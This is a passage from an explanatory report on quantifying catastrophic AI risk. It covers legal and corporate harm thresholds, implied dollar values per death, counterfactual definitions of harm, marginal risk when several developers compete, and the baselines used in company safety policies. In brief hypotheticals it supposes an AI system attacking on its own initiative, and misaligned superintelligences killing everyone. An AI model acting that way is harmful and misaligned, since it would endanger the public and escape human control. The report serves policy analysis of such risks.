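The two surveys disagree much less than it appears from the 21.5% and 0.3% figures, but the Delphi figure for a single risk is still above the 16% that LEAP's experts gave to a smaller event from any AI cause. Finding out how much of that difference is real would require asking both panels the same question.

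### Numbers in laws and company frameworks

Legislators and companies have also had to decide how large the harm must be. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident.

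The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two numbers and also requires a single incident. The act does not count a fall in the value of shares as a loss of property. This exclusion matters because bad news about a large company can reduce its market value by more than $1 billion in a day. New York will enforce the act from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

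Both thresholds once required more victims. A California State Assembly committee's analysis from the summer of 2025 describes a version of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) gives the threshold that New York's legislature first passed as 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. Legislators in both states later lowered the number of people to 50 and left the dollar amount unchanged.

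Both definitions set a threshold for the size of the harm, the horizontal axis of the exceedance chart, but not for its probability, the vertical axis. A developer knows that more than 50 deaths would count, but has to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million chance of that many deaths is a "material" risk.

The statutes' $1 billion threshold applies to a "single incident", which excludes a great deal of harm. Anterola and colleagues made an illustrative estimate that public access to one advanced model could enable about $68 billion a year in extra cybercrime. Nearly three quarters of that came from phishing, email fraud and common malware. They point out that most of these crimes are far too small to approach the threshold individually, so the annual total could far exceed $1 billion without any incident reaching it.

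Companies tend to set a higher threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", wording close to that of the two statutes.

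The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that developers share no quantitative definition of catastrophic potential, although it offers "tens of billions of dollars" as a guide. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Government definitions also vary. The forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, and a US emergency agency's definition with no numbers.

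### Dollars per death

A threshold defined as either a number of deaths or a dollar amount implies a dollar value for each death, which is the dollar amount divided by the number of deaths. SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, for example, implies $20 million per person.

US agencies have an official figure for comparison, the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current value for analyses with a 2025 base year.

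The last row of the table comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a Forecasting Research Institute dashboard on which several AI models forecast catastrophes.

| Threshold | People | Money | Dollars per person | Compared with $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million | 1.4 times |
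| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Roughly $100 million | About 7 times |
| Delphi study's "catastrophic" | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | $100,000 | About 1/140 |
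| LEAP's harm event | At least 50 dead | $100 billion | $2 billion | About 140 times |
| LEAP's global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead | None | None | None |
| AIRO, one of several levels | 100,000 dead | $220 billion | $2.2 million | About 1/6 |

The implied price of a death runs from $100,000 to $2 billion, a 20,000-fold range. The two state laws come closest to the official value, though their figure covers serious injuries as well as deaths.

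People who write "or" into a harm threshold rarely mean to set an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Legislators list the two separately so that the law covers both a gas leak that destroys little property and a cyberattack that injures nobody. When legislators in California and New York cut the number of people from 100 to 50, they were presumably trying to cover smaller disasters rather than to change the value of a life, even though the implied price per person doubled from $10 million to $20 million.

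In practice, the threshold nonetheless sets an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. A developer has the same legal duties whether a risk involves 51 deaths or $1.1 billion of ruined property, and a forecaster gives one probability for both. The exchange rate also determines which kind of harm dominates the forecast. At the official US value of a life, $100 billion corresponds to about 7,000 deaths. LEAP's smaller threshold could be reached with only 50 deaths, so its experts' 62% forecast is probably mostly about deaths. The Delphi study pairs the same sum with a million deaths, so its catastrophic level is far easier to reach through economic damage.

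AIRO is the exception, because the Forecasting Research Institute explicitly treats its $220 billion in economic damages as equivalent to its 100,000 deaths. That is $2.2 million per death, which is low by American standards, at which $220 billion would correspond to about 15,500 deaths. A lower value may be reasonable for a worldwide measure, since people with lower incomes can pay less to reduce their risks.

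The official value changes over time and is disputed. The US Department of Transportation put it at $9.1 million for 2012, when $1 billion corresponded to 110 deaths. At today's value, $1 billion corresponds to 70. As prices and incomes rise, a fixed limit of $1 billion will include smaller and smaller disasters, which is not true of a limit of 50 people. Other agencies set their own values. According to comments cited in the Federal Register (2026), the Consumer Product Safety Commission had proposed doubling the adult value for children.

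### Heavy tails

A threshold picks out one point on the exceedance curve. Expected harm, the average harm weighted by probability, depends on the whole curve. For deaths, it is the sum of the exceedance probabilities at every magnitude:

Expected deaths = P(X ≥ 1) + P(X ≥ 2) + P(X ≥ 3) + …

The difference matters most for heavy-tailed losses, where very large harms are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Take two invented risks. Risk A has a 10% chance each year of an accident that kills exactly 100 people. Risk B has a 1% chance each year of an event that kills at least 50, and that chance falls only tenfold for each hundredfold increase in deaths. For simplicity, suppose that B can kill only 50, 5,000, 500,000 or 50 million people.

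| Yearly figure | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 50 deaths | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of at least 5,000 deaths | 0 | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least 500,000 deaths | 0 | 0.01% |
| Chance of 50 million deaths | 0 | 0.001% |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 550 |

With a threshold of 50 deaths, A looks ten times worse than B, but by expected deaths B is 55 times worse. A threshold of 5,000 deaths would also make B look worse, so someone could make either risk look more serious by choosing the threshold.

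About 500 of B's 550 expected deaths come from the worst outcome, which has a yearly chance of one in 100,000. If the true chance were ten times lower, the total would fall to about 100, and if it were ten times higher, the total would rise to about 5,000. It would be hard to tell from experience which of these chances was right. Over 50 years, A would typically cause about five accidents, while B would have a 60% chance of causing none, so ranking the two by past deaths would probably put them in the wrong order.

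Laws have good reason to use thresholds, because a court can establish that 51 people died but not that a risk had an expected toll of 550. This does not justify dividing a safety budget according to each risk's chance of passing one threshold, which would send most of the money to risk A. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm as their basic measure for cyberattacks and biological weapons. An analyst who does this for a heavy-tailed risk should also publish the probability of exceeding each of several levels of harm, so that readers can see how much of the expected harm depends on the rarest outcome.

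Averaging scores on a severity scale can hide large differences in expected harm. Saeri and colleagues rank their risks by mean severity from 1 to 5, and three risks tie at 3.49 even though their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. On that scale, a risk certain to kill 1,000 people would score 4. A risk with an even chance of killing 50 people or five million would also have a mean score of 4, although its expected toll would be about 2.5 million.

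## When AI can be said to have made the difference

Suppose an attacker plans a bombing with a chatbot's help and 60 people die. The chatbot's maker might accept these facts and still deny that the chatbot made a difference, because the attacker could have used a rival's chatbot. To settle the argument, the maker and its critics need to agree on a rule for attributing harm. Many such rules start from the idea that an outcome would not have happened without its cause.

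### The counterfactual comparative account

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), treated harm as a setback to a person's interests. Identifying a setback requires a point of comparison, and the person's earlier condition is not always the right one. If a thief steals a prize cheque from the post, the winner is no poorer than the day before but would have been richer without the theft.

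On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if they are worse off than they would have been without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition of harm. Marginal risk makes the same comparison between probabilities, so it has many of the same difficulties.

Because of those difficulties, the philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) and recommended replacing it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern quote him and argue that a more precise account of causation can answer his criticism.

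### Hard cases

In an example from Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

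A defender of the account can reply that the heart attack harmed Batman because it shortened his life by a millisecond, but this makes the harm absurdly small. The reply works better when the second cause would come later. In the earlier example, a supervirus arrives in 2035 with AI and in 2038 without it, so AI shortens the victims' lives by three years, which is clearly a serious loss.

Overdetermination is a different problem because neither cause comes first. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, each with a shot that would have been fatal on its own. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so on the counterfactual account neither did any harm.

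Parfit's solution is to apply the account to the group. The victim would have lived if neither gunman had fired, so together they harmed him, and each acted wrongly by taking part. To exclude bystanders, Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies whose products are close substitutes.

The account counts too many omissions as harms. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, yet few people would say that Batman harmed him. Failing to water a neighbour's plants after promising to looks much more like a harm. The usual reply is that an omission harms someone only if they could reasonably expect the act. Without a limit like this, an AI company that delayed a medical model would harm every patient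 the model might have cured.

Parfit's non-identity problem concerns people who do not exist yet. Suppose a country chooses to use up its resources, which raises living standards for two centuries and lowers them afterwards. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children. After enough time, no one alive would have existed without the policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, although it looks like a bad choice.

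Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people live less well is worse, whoever those people are. This helps with claims about AI in the distant future, since widespread AI would also affect who is born. For example, forecasts of average income in 2200 with and without AI can be compared even if different people would exist in each case. But Parfit's principle covers only populations of equal size, and AI could easily change how many people are born.

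### Two formal definitions written with AI in view

Richens and colleagues, then at DeepMind and two health technology companies, wanted a measure of harm that an AI system could use when making decisions. They compare the result of an action with the result of a *default action*. For a medicine the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision it might be standard clinical practice. In simplified form:

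Expected harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action)

Utility is a number measuring how well off the person is. The "max" means that a case counts towards harm only if the person would have done better under the default. If they would have done worse, the case counts as benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are equal, but compared with no treatment, treatment 1 saves 30 patients in every 100 and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have recovered.

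The risk difference can hide harm in the same way. If AI systems prevented ten attacks and enabled ten others of the same size, the difference would be zero, even though the people killed in the second ten would have lived without AI. To reveal this harm, an analyst has to estimate the prevented and enabled attacks separately.

That is difficult, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The survival rates alone (50% without treatment, 80% with it) are compatible with treatment 2 killing from zero to 20 of every 100 patients treated, all of whom would have lived without it. To get the figure of 10, one must also assume something about how the treatment works. Richens and colleagues therefore require a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others.

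Such a model can also give the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that a harm that followed an act would not have happened without it. In the earlier invented case, AI raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%. Assuming that AI never prevents an attack, there is a 50% chance that an attack in the world with AI would not have happened without AI. If AI instead raised the chance from 50% to 51%, the probability of necessity would be only about 2%. A court examining a single attack would have far more reason to blame AI in the first case, although the risk difference is the same in both.

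Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead of a default action. The default is a level of well-being, and someone can be harmed only if they end up below it. Not tipping a waiter harms the waiter in the United States, where the default includes a tip, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the default, and see this as a strength because it brings the disagreement into the open.

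Their definition has two conditions:

1. The person's utility is below the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Whether an event counts as a harm depends mostly on what "caused" means. Under the ordinary test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would change without the act. Beckers and colleagues allow other facts to be held fixed at their actual values when applying this test. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. It also harmed him, because being dead is worse than the default of being alive.

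The simple formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm for the same case, since Batman would have died under the default too. Their more general definition handles pre-emption by counting harm only along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this definition includes no method for choosing the paths, so an analyst could pick the ones that give a preferred answer. The objection seems fair, although anyone building a causal model also has to choose the variables, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge.

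Their second objection concerns the default action. A doctor prescribes the drug that guidelines recommend, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor took the default action, so the measured harm is zero. Likewise, if the default for an AI company were the industry's usual safeguards, a company that used them would by definition have done no harm, however many people died.

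When two gunmen shoot a victim at the same time, Beckers and colleagues' definition gives the same answer as Parfit does. If we remove one shot and hold the other fixed, the victim still dies, so neither shot alone is a cause. If we remove both, the victim survives, so the pair is the cause and each shot is only part of it.

Beckers and colleagues' example of a self-driving car shows how a verdict can depend on which options are compared. The car detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, but its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. It steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, who would have been hurt much more badly in a collision. The car harmed Bob, but Beckers and colleagues do not count this as *strict* harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob agrees with the manufacturer about what happened in the crash but uses a different baseline. He says that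 the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved clear. If that option belongs in the comparison and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

### Attribution rules in use

Laws and company frameworks don't use causal equations. They rely on short phrases, some of which give opposite answers in the same case.

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. The model need not be the only cause, though "materially" presumably rules out trivial help. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from publicly accessible information. A model's answer therefore does not count if the attacker could have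 found the same information in a textbook. But the statute limits this exclusion to information available from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a developer cannot avoid the definition by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

Meta's 2025 rule was much narrower. The *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario that could lead to catastrophe. According to the commentary *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, if a model gave significant uplift (a real improvement in an attacker's performance), Meta would have to reduce the danger before releasing it externally. It would have to stop development only if the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the danger.

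Meta has since replaced that wording. Version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The new phrase is close to California's, and the model no longer has to be the only way to carry out the attack.

The AIRO dashboard uses a third rule. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI models for the probability of a global catastrophe in which AI was "the proximate cause". Lawyers use this term for a cause connected closely enough to a harm to justify holding someone responsible, and they often treat another person's deliberate crime as breaking the connection. Ordinary readers may think it means the cause nearest in time or space. The California Supreme Court rejected a standard jury instruction on proximate cause in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), partly because jurors could read it that way.

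If an equally able model had been free to download, the attacker in the earlier example who used one chatbot would easily have switched to it, and the same people would have died. The table leaves out the size of the harm, which differs between the rules, and shows only whether the chatbot's part in the attack would count under each rule.

| Rule | An equal model was freely available | Nothing else could have helped |
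|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual account | No | Yes |
| Beckers and colleagues' definition | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53: "materially contribute" | Yes, if the help was substantial | Yes |
| Meta in 2025: "uniquely enable" | No | Yes |
| Meta now: "substantially contribute" | Yes, if the help was substantial | Yes |
| AIRO: "the proximate cause" | Probably not, since a person chose to attack | Probably not |

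"Uniquely enable" follows the counterfactual account and has the same problem with substitutes. If two companies offered equally dangerous models, neither would uniquely enable the attack, and both companies could conclude that they had not reached the threshold. Meta's new wording avoids this result. Under AIRO's rule, the second model is irrelevant, because the answer depends on who or what carried out the attack. An AI system that attacked on its own initiative would be more likely to count under this rule, even if another system would otherwise have done the same.

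The choice of rule also affects how to read a forecast. AIRO's models gave a 6% chance that an AI-caused catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause. The difference, 2.5 percentage points, is not necessarily the risk there would be without AI.

But the 2.5% may include the risk that terrorists release an AI-designed virus, if forecasters treat the terrorists as the proximate cause. A world without AI might avoid that disaster. Conversely, some AI-caused catastrophes may pre-empt a war or pandemic that would have killed as many people before 2050, and AI may prevent other disasters. The risk in a world without AI could therefore be above or below 2.5%. To estimate marginal risk, someone would have to ask forecasters about that world directly.

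The subtraction does help locate a disagreement. The human experts on the institute's LEAP panel gave a median probability of 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 4.2% for one from any cause, which leaves 2.2% for other causes. Medians do not subtract exactly, but the experts and the AI models seem to roughly agree about other catastrophes and to differ mostly about those caused by AI.

### Several dangerous developers

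The problem raised by an attacker who can choose between two chatbots also arises on a larger scale, across the whole industry. Suppose that three companies each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that all three avoid it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, so the total risk is 99.2%. With only two companies, it would be 96%. Each of the three can therefore correctly say that its presence adds only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk.

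If each company instead had a 1% chance of causing the disaster, the total risk would be 2.97% and the third company would add 0.98 percentage points, almost all of its own 1%. In general, if each company's chance is *p*, the third adds *p*(1 − *p*)², because its failure changes the outcome only when neither of the other two fails.

| Each company's own risk | Total risk with three | Added by the third | Equal share of the total |
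|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 0.99 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 33.3% | 70.4% | 14.8 points | 23.5 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 33.1 points |
| 99% | 99.9999% | 0.01 points | 33.3 points |

As each company's chance of causing disaster increases, the risk added by the third company rises at first, peaks when that chance is one in three, and then falls towards zero. Marginal analysis therefore understates the danger most when the total risk is greatest. It can also make a company look less dangerous because its rivals are careless. A company with an 80% chance of causing disaster adds 80 percentage points of risk if it has no rivals, but only 3.2 if it has two equally dangerous ones, even though its safeguards are the same.

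The last column uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a total among the players in a cooperative game. It is the average of what each company adds across every possible order of arrival. At 80%, the first to arrive adds 80 points, the second 16 and the third 3.2. Each company comes first, second and third equally often, so its average is 33.1 points. This is a third of the total because the companies are identical.

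The Shapley value is clearly better for dividing responsibility, because Shapley shares always add up to the whole risk. The three marginal contributions at 80% total only 9.6 points, so if each company had to insure against its marginal contribution alone, nobody would cover the other 89.6 points.

Assigning each company a share of the risk is worse for deciding what one company should do, for a reason Parfit gave in 1984. Four people can together rescue 100 trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to step in. You could be one of the four, or save ten other people alone. Your equal share of the miners would be 25 lives, but the miners will live whether or not you join, so you should save the ten. Similarly, if three companies each have an independent 80% chance of causing the harm, shutting one down would reduce the total risk by 3.2 percentage points, not by its share of 33.1. An agreement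 that shut down all three would reduce it by 99.2 points.

These figures assume that the disasters are independent, which is doubtful for companies that use similar methods. If the methods had a 1% chance of being dangerous for every company and were otherwise safe for all of them, the total risk would be 1% and the third company would add nothing to it. Marginal risk can therefore understate a company's part even when the total is small.

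Competition works in the opposite direction. Suppose a third company with a 1% risk enters, and the other two hurry in response, raising their own risks from 1% to 1.5%. The total risk then rises from 1.99% to 3.95%, so the newcomer has added nearly two percentage points, about twice its own risk.

### Krueger's case against marginal risk

The AI researcher David Krueger has argued that AI policy should not rely on marginal risk at all. Krueger's main analogy is a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct does not become acceptable if another laboratory is equally careless. Krueger adds that other safety-critical industries don't usually excuse a danger on these grounds, and that companies should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks instead of taking one another's behaviour as fixed.

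Krueger also makes some practical objections. Only about three to ten developers build the most advanced AI, so on a naive calculation, one developer's marginal risk should still be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. Developers could also make each increase look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. And if ten companies each raised the risk by 1% in a month, the total risk would rise by about 10%.

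One reader replied with a version of the 80% calculation. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone and, if it does, a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough to prevent that. The first to succeed determines what happens to everyone. The chance of doom is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three, so most of the risk comes with the first developer, and the third adds only 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total.

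Krueger accepted that the naive calculation was wrong when several developers could each cause the same catastrophe, and noted that it is more accurate for smaller risks. But the correction doesn't make marginal risk a good standard for approving models. In the reader's example, every developer could pass a test that allowed three extra percentage points of risk, and humanity would still have an 89% chance of dying. The reader called the scenario terrible and agreed that the calculation leaves out coordination.

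Krueger also suggested that such high stakes change the kind of coordination that companies need. Few companies would want to run a project with an 80% chance of killing everyone, even if they had no rivals. Their position is therefore closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the others do. Companies might then stop if they were assured that their rivals had stopped, without any punishment for those who carry on.

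Another objection was that Krueger had mistaken why people work at companies such as Anthropic. According to this objection, they believe that their own contribution improves the odds of a good future, not that one more dangerous developer hardly matters. Krueger answered that the argument was against using marginal risk as an institutional standard, whatever individuals' reasons might be.

The objection has some force, because a developer's marginal contribution to risk can be negative. Suppose the third developer in the reader's race had a 40% chance of aligning its system, while the other two still had 10%. The chance of doom would fall from 86.4% with two developers to 79.4% with three. The newcomer would reduce the total risk if its chance of success was above about 19% and its arrival did not make the others less careful. A company that justifies its existence this way therefore needs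 evidence about its own chance of success and its effect on its rivals.

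## Which world a new model is compared with

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually asks how much danger the model would add, which is called its marginal risk. The answer depends on which world the company compares it with. The model might add a great deal of danger to a world without modern AI, but almost none to one where a rival already offers something similar. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), calls marginal risk a generally sensible measure because absolute risk is hard to quantify. Catastrophes are too rare to count how often models cause them, but testers can check whether people do better with one tool than with another.

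### Six baselines

In a hypothetical test, novices attempt a dangerous laboratory task, and 30% of those who use a new model succeed. The table compares this group with six other groups.

| What the comparison group uses | Success rate | New model's advantage | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only books and web searches | 5% | 25 points | How much does AI help attackers in total? |
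| The technology of a fixed date, such as 2023 | 8% | 22 points | How much easier has the task become since then? |
| The company's previous model | 24% | 6 points | Are the company's existing safeguards still enough? |
| A competitor's model | 29% | 1 point | Would an attacker do as well elsewhere? |
| The best open-weight model | 20% | 10 points | What can attackers already do with a model that nobody can withdraw? |
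| A human expert's help | 50% | −20 points | Could the model replace a specialist whom an attacker would otherwise have to recruit? |

The company could truthfully say that its model adds one percentage point to a novice's chances, and a critic could truthfully say that it adds 25.

A fixed-date baseline differs slightly from a baseline of a world without AI. If laboratory kits improved so much by 2030 that 15% of novices succeeded without AI, a comparison with 2023 would attribute the effect of better kits to AI, while a comparison with a 2030 world without AI would not.

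The company's previous model is a convenient baseline because the company knows it well. But the six-point advantage would look the same whether the previous model was harmless or already far too dangerous.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. It is a firmer baseline than a competitor's closed chatbot because the competitor could tighten its safeguards at any time, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect their own weights from theft, but it is less clear whether the Code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse.

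The idea of marginal risk became prominent in AI through an argument about open-weight models. By 2024, when Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, several studies had warned that such models could help people make bioweapons or run scams. A study might show that a model gave dangerous information but not test whether a search engine gave it too.

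Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing such a claim. An analyst identifies the threat, establishes how large the risk already is without open models, and checks how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied these steps to earlier studies of cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added. They did not conclude that the added risk was zero, although people sometimes use "no evidence of marginal risk" as if it meant that.

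### Ten releases

A baseline that includes existing AI models rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, therefore divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not use the two types consistently.

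Alaga and Chen worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this "risk creep".

Small increases in risk can add up quickly. Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophic misuse is 1% before modern AI, and each of ten releases raises the risk by a tenth of its current value. One regulator uses a post-AI test and forbids any release that raises the risk by more than 15% over its level with the best model already available. Another uses a pre-AI test and forbids any release that takes the risk above 2%, double the original level.

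| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Points added | Post-AI test | Pre-AI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | – | – | – |
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 | Pass | Pass |
| 4th | 1.46% | 0.13 | Pass | Pass |
| 7th | 1.95% | 0.18 | Pass | Pass |
| 8th | 2.14% | 0.19 | Pass | Fail |
| 9th | 2.36% | 0.21 | Pass | Fail |
| 10th | 2.59% | 0.24 | Pass | Fail |

All ten releases pass the post-AI test, but together they raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level. Fifteen more releases of the same kind would also pass and would take the risk above 10%. Because each release adds a tenth of the current risk, the absolute increases grow, and the tenth release adds more than twice as much as the first.

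The pre-AI test detects the problem at the eighth release, but it places the whole burden on the eighth developer. That developer adds 0.19 percentage points of risk, while the previous seven added 0.95 in total and passed. Blocking the eighth release would leave the risk at 1.95%, almost double the original level, and the eighth developer could reasonably object that the others had used up the permitted increase.

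Both tests are sensible. The post-AI test estimates how much difference one release would make, given everything already available, while the pre-AI test checks whether AI has made the world too dangerous overall. A society that wanted to stay below 2% would need to use the pre-AI test and apply the limit to all eight developers, for example by requiring better safeguards on the models already released. This fits Alaga and Chen's recommendation that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They also want developers to specify which type of baseline they use and to be more open about the factors behind the risk.

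Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Small improvements over several releases can therefore add up until one triggers a new analysis. If each model were compared only with the last one released, a company could keep making small improvements indefinitely without triggering an analysis.

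### What the companies have written down

Anthropic uses a fixed date as a baseline for one of its most serious thresholds, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number (for example, hundreds) of world-leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as, for instance, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The threshold therefore combines two baselines from the table, the human expert and the fixed date. Under the 2023 baseline, Anthropic's model would still cross the threshold even if a rival had an equally capable model in 2026.

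A world with the models of 2023 includes GPT-4, so it differs from a world without AI. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic gives no date for that threshold, so a reader has to guess what the help is compared with.

These thresholds determine when a model counts as dangerous, and Anthropic has changed its approach to what it must do next. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as the newest in December 2026, the company argues that what matters to society is the risk from the whole industry. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for everyone,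 and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's description of its old commitment as applying "without regard to" what other developers did is not quite accurate. Version 2.2 had a footnote, which GovAI calls an "escape clause", that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic reserved this for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. It broadened the clause in October 2024.

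GovAI identifies a more important change in what Anthropic promises by default. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if rivals had none. Now it promises more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

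In exchange, the company has to disclose more. In its regular Risk Reports, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument from marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

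If the eighth release in the example were Anthropic's and the company considered 2.14% a high risk, it would have to publish that judgement and get the extra approvals, but it could still release the model. The policy sets no level of total risk at which the company must stop.

OpenAI also uses different baselines at different stages. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This is a pre-AI baseline, since 2021 was the year before ChatGPT, and OpenAI repeated it in the Frontier Governance Framework. But when OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, which is a post-AI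 comparison.

The Preparedness Framework also has a section on marginal risk. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

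The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer limits the damage. If every company followed the same rule, standards could fall towards those of the weakest company but not below them. But OpenAI does not say how far ahead it must stay, so a tiny margin would satisfy the wording.

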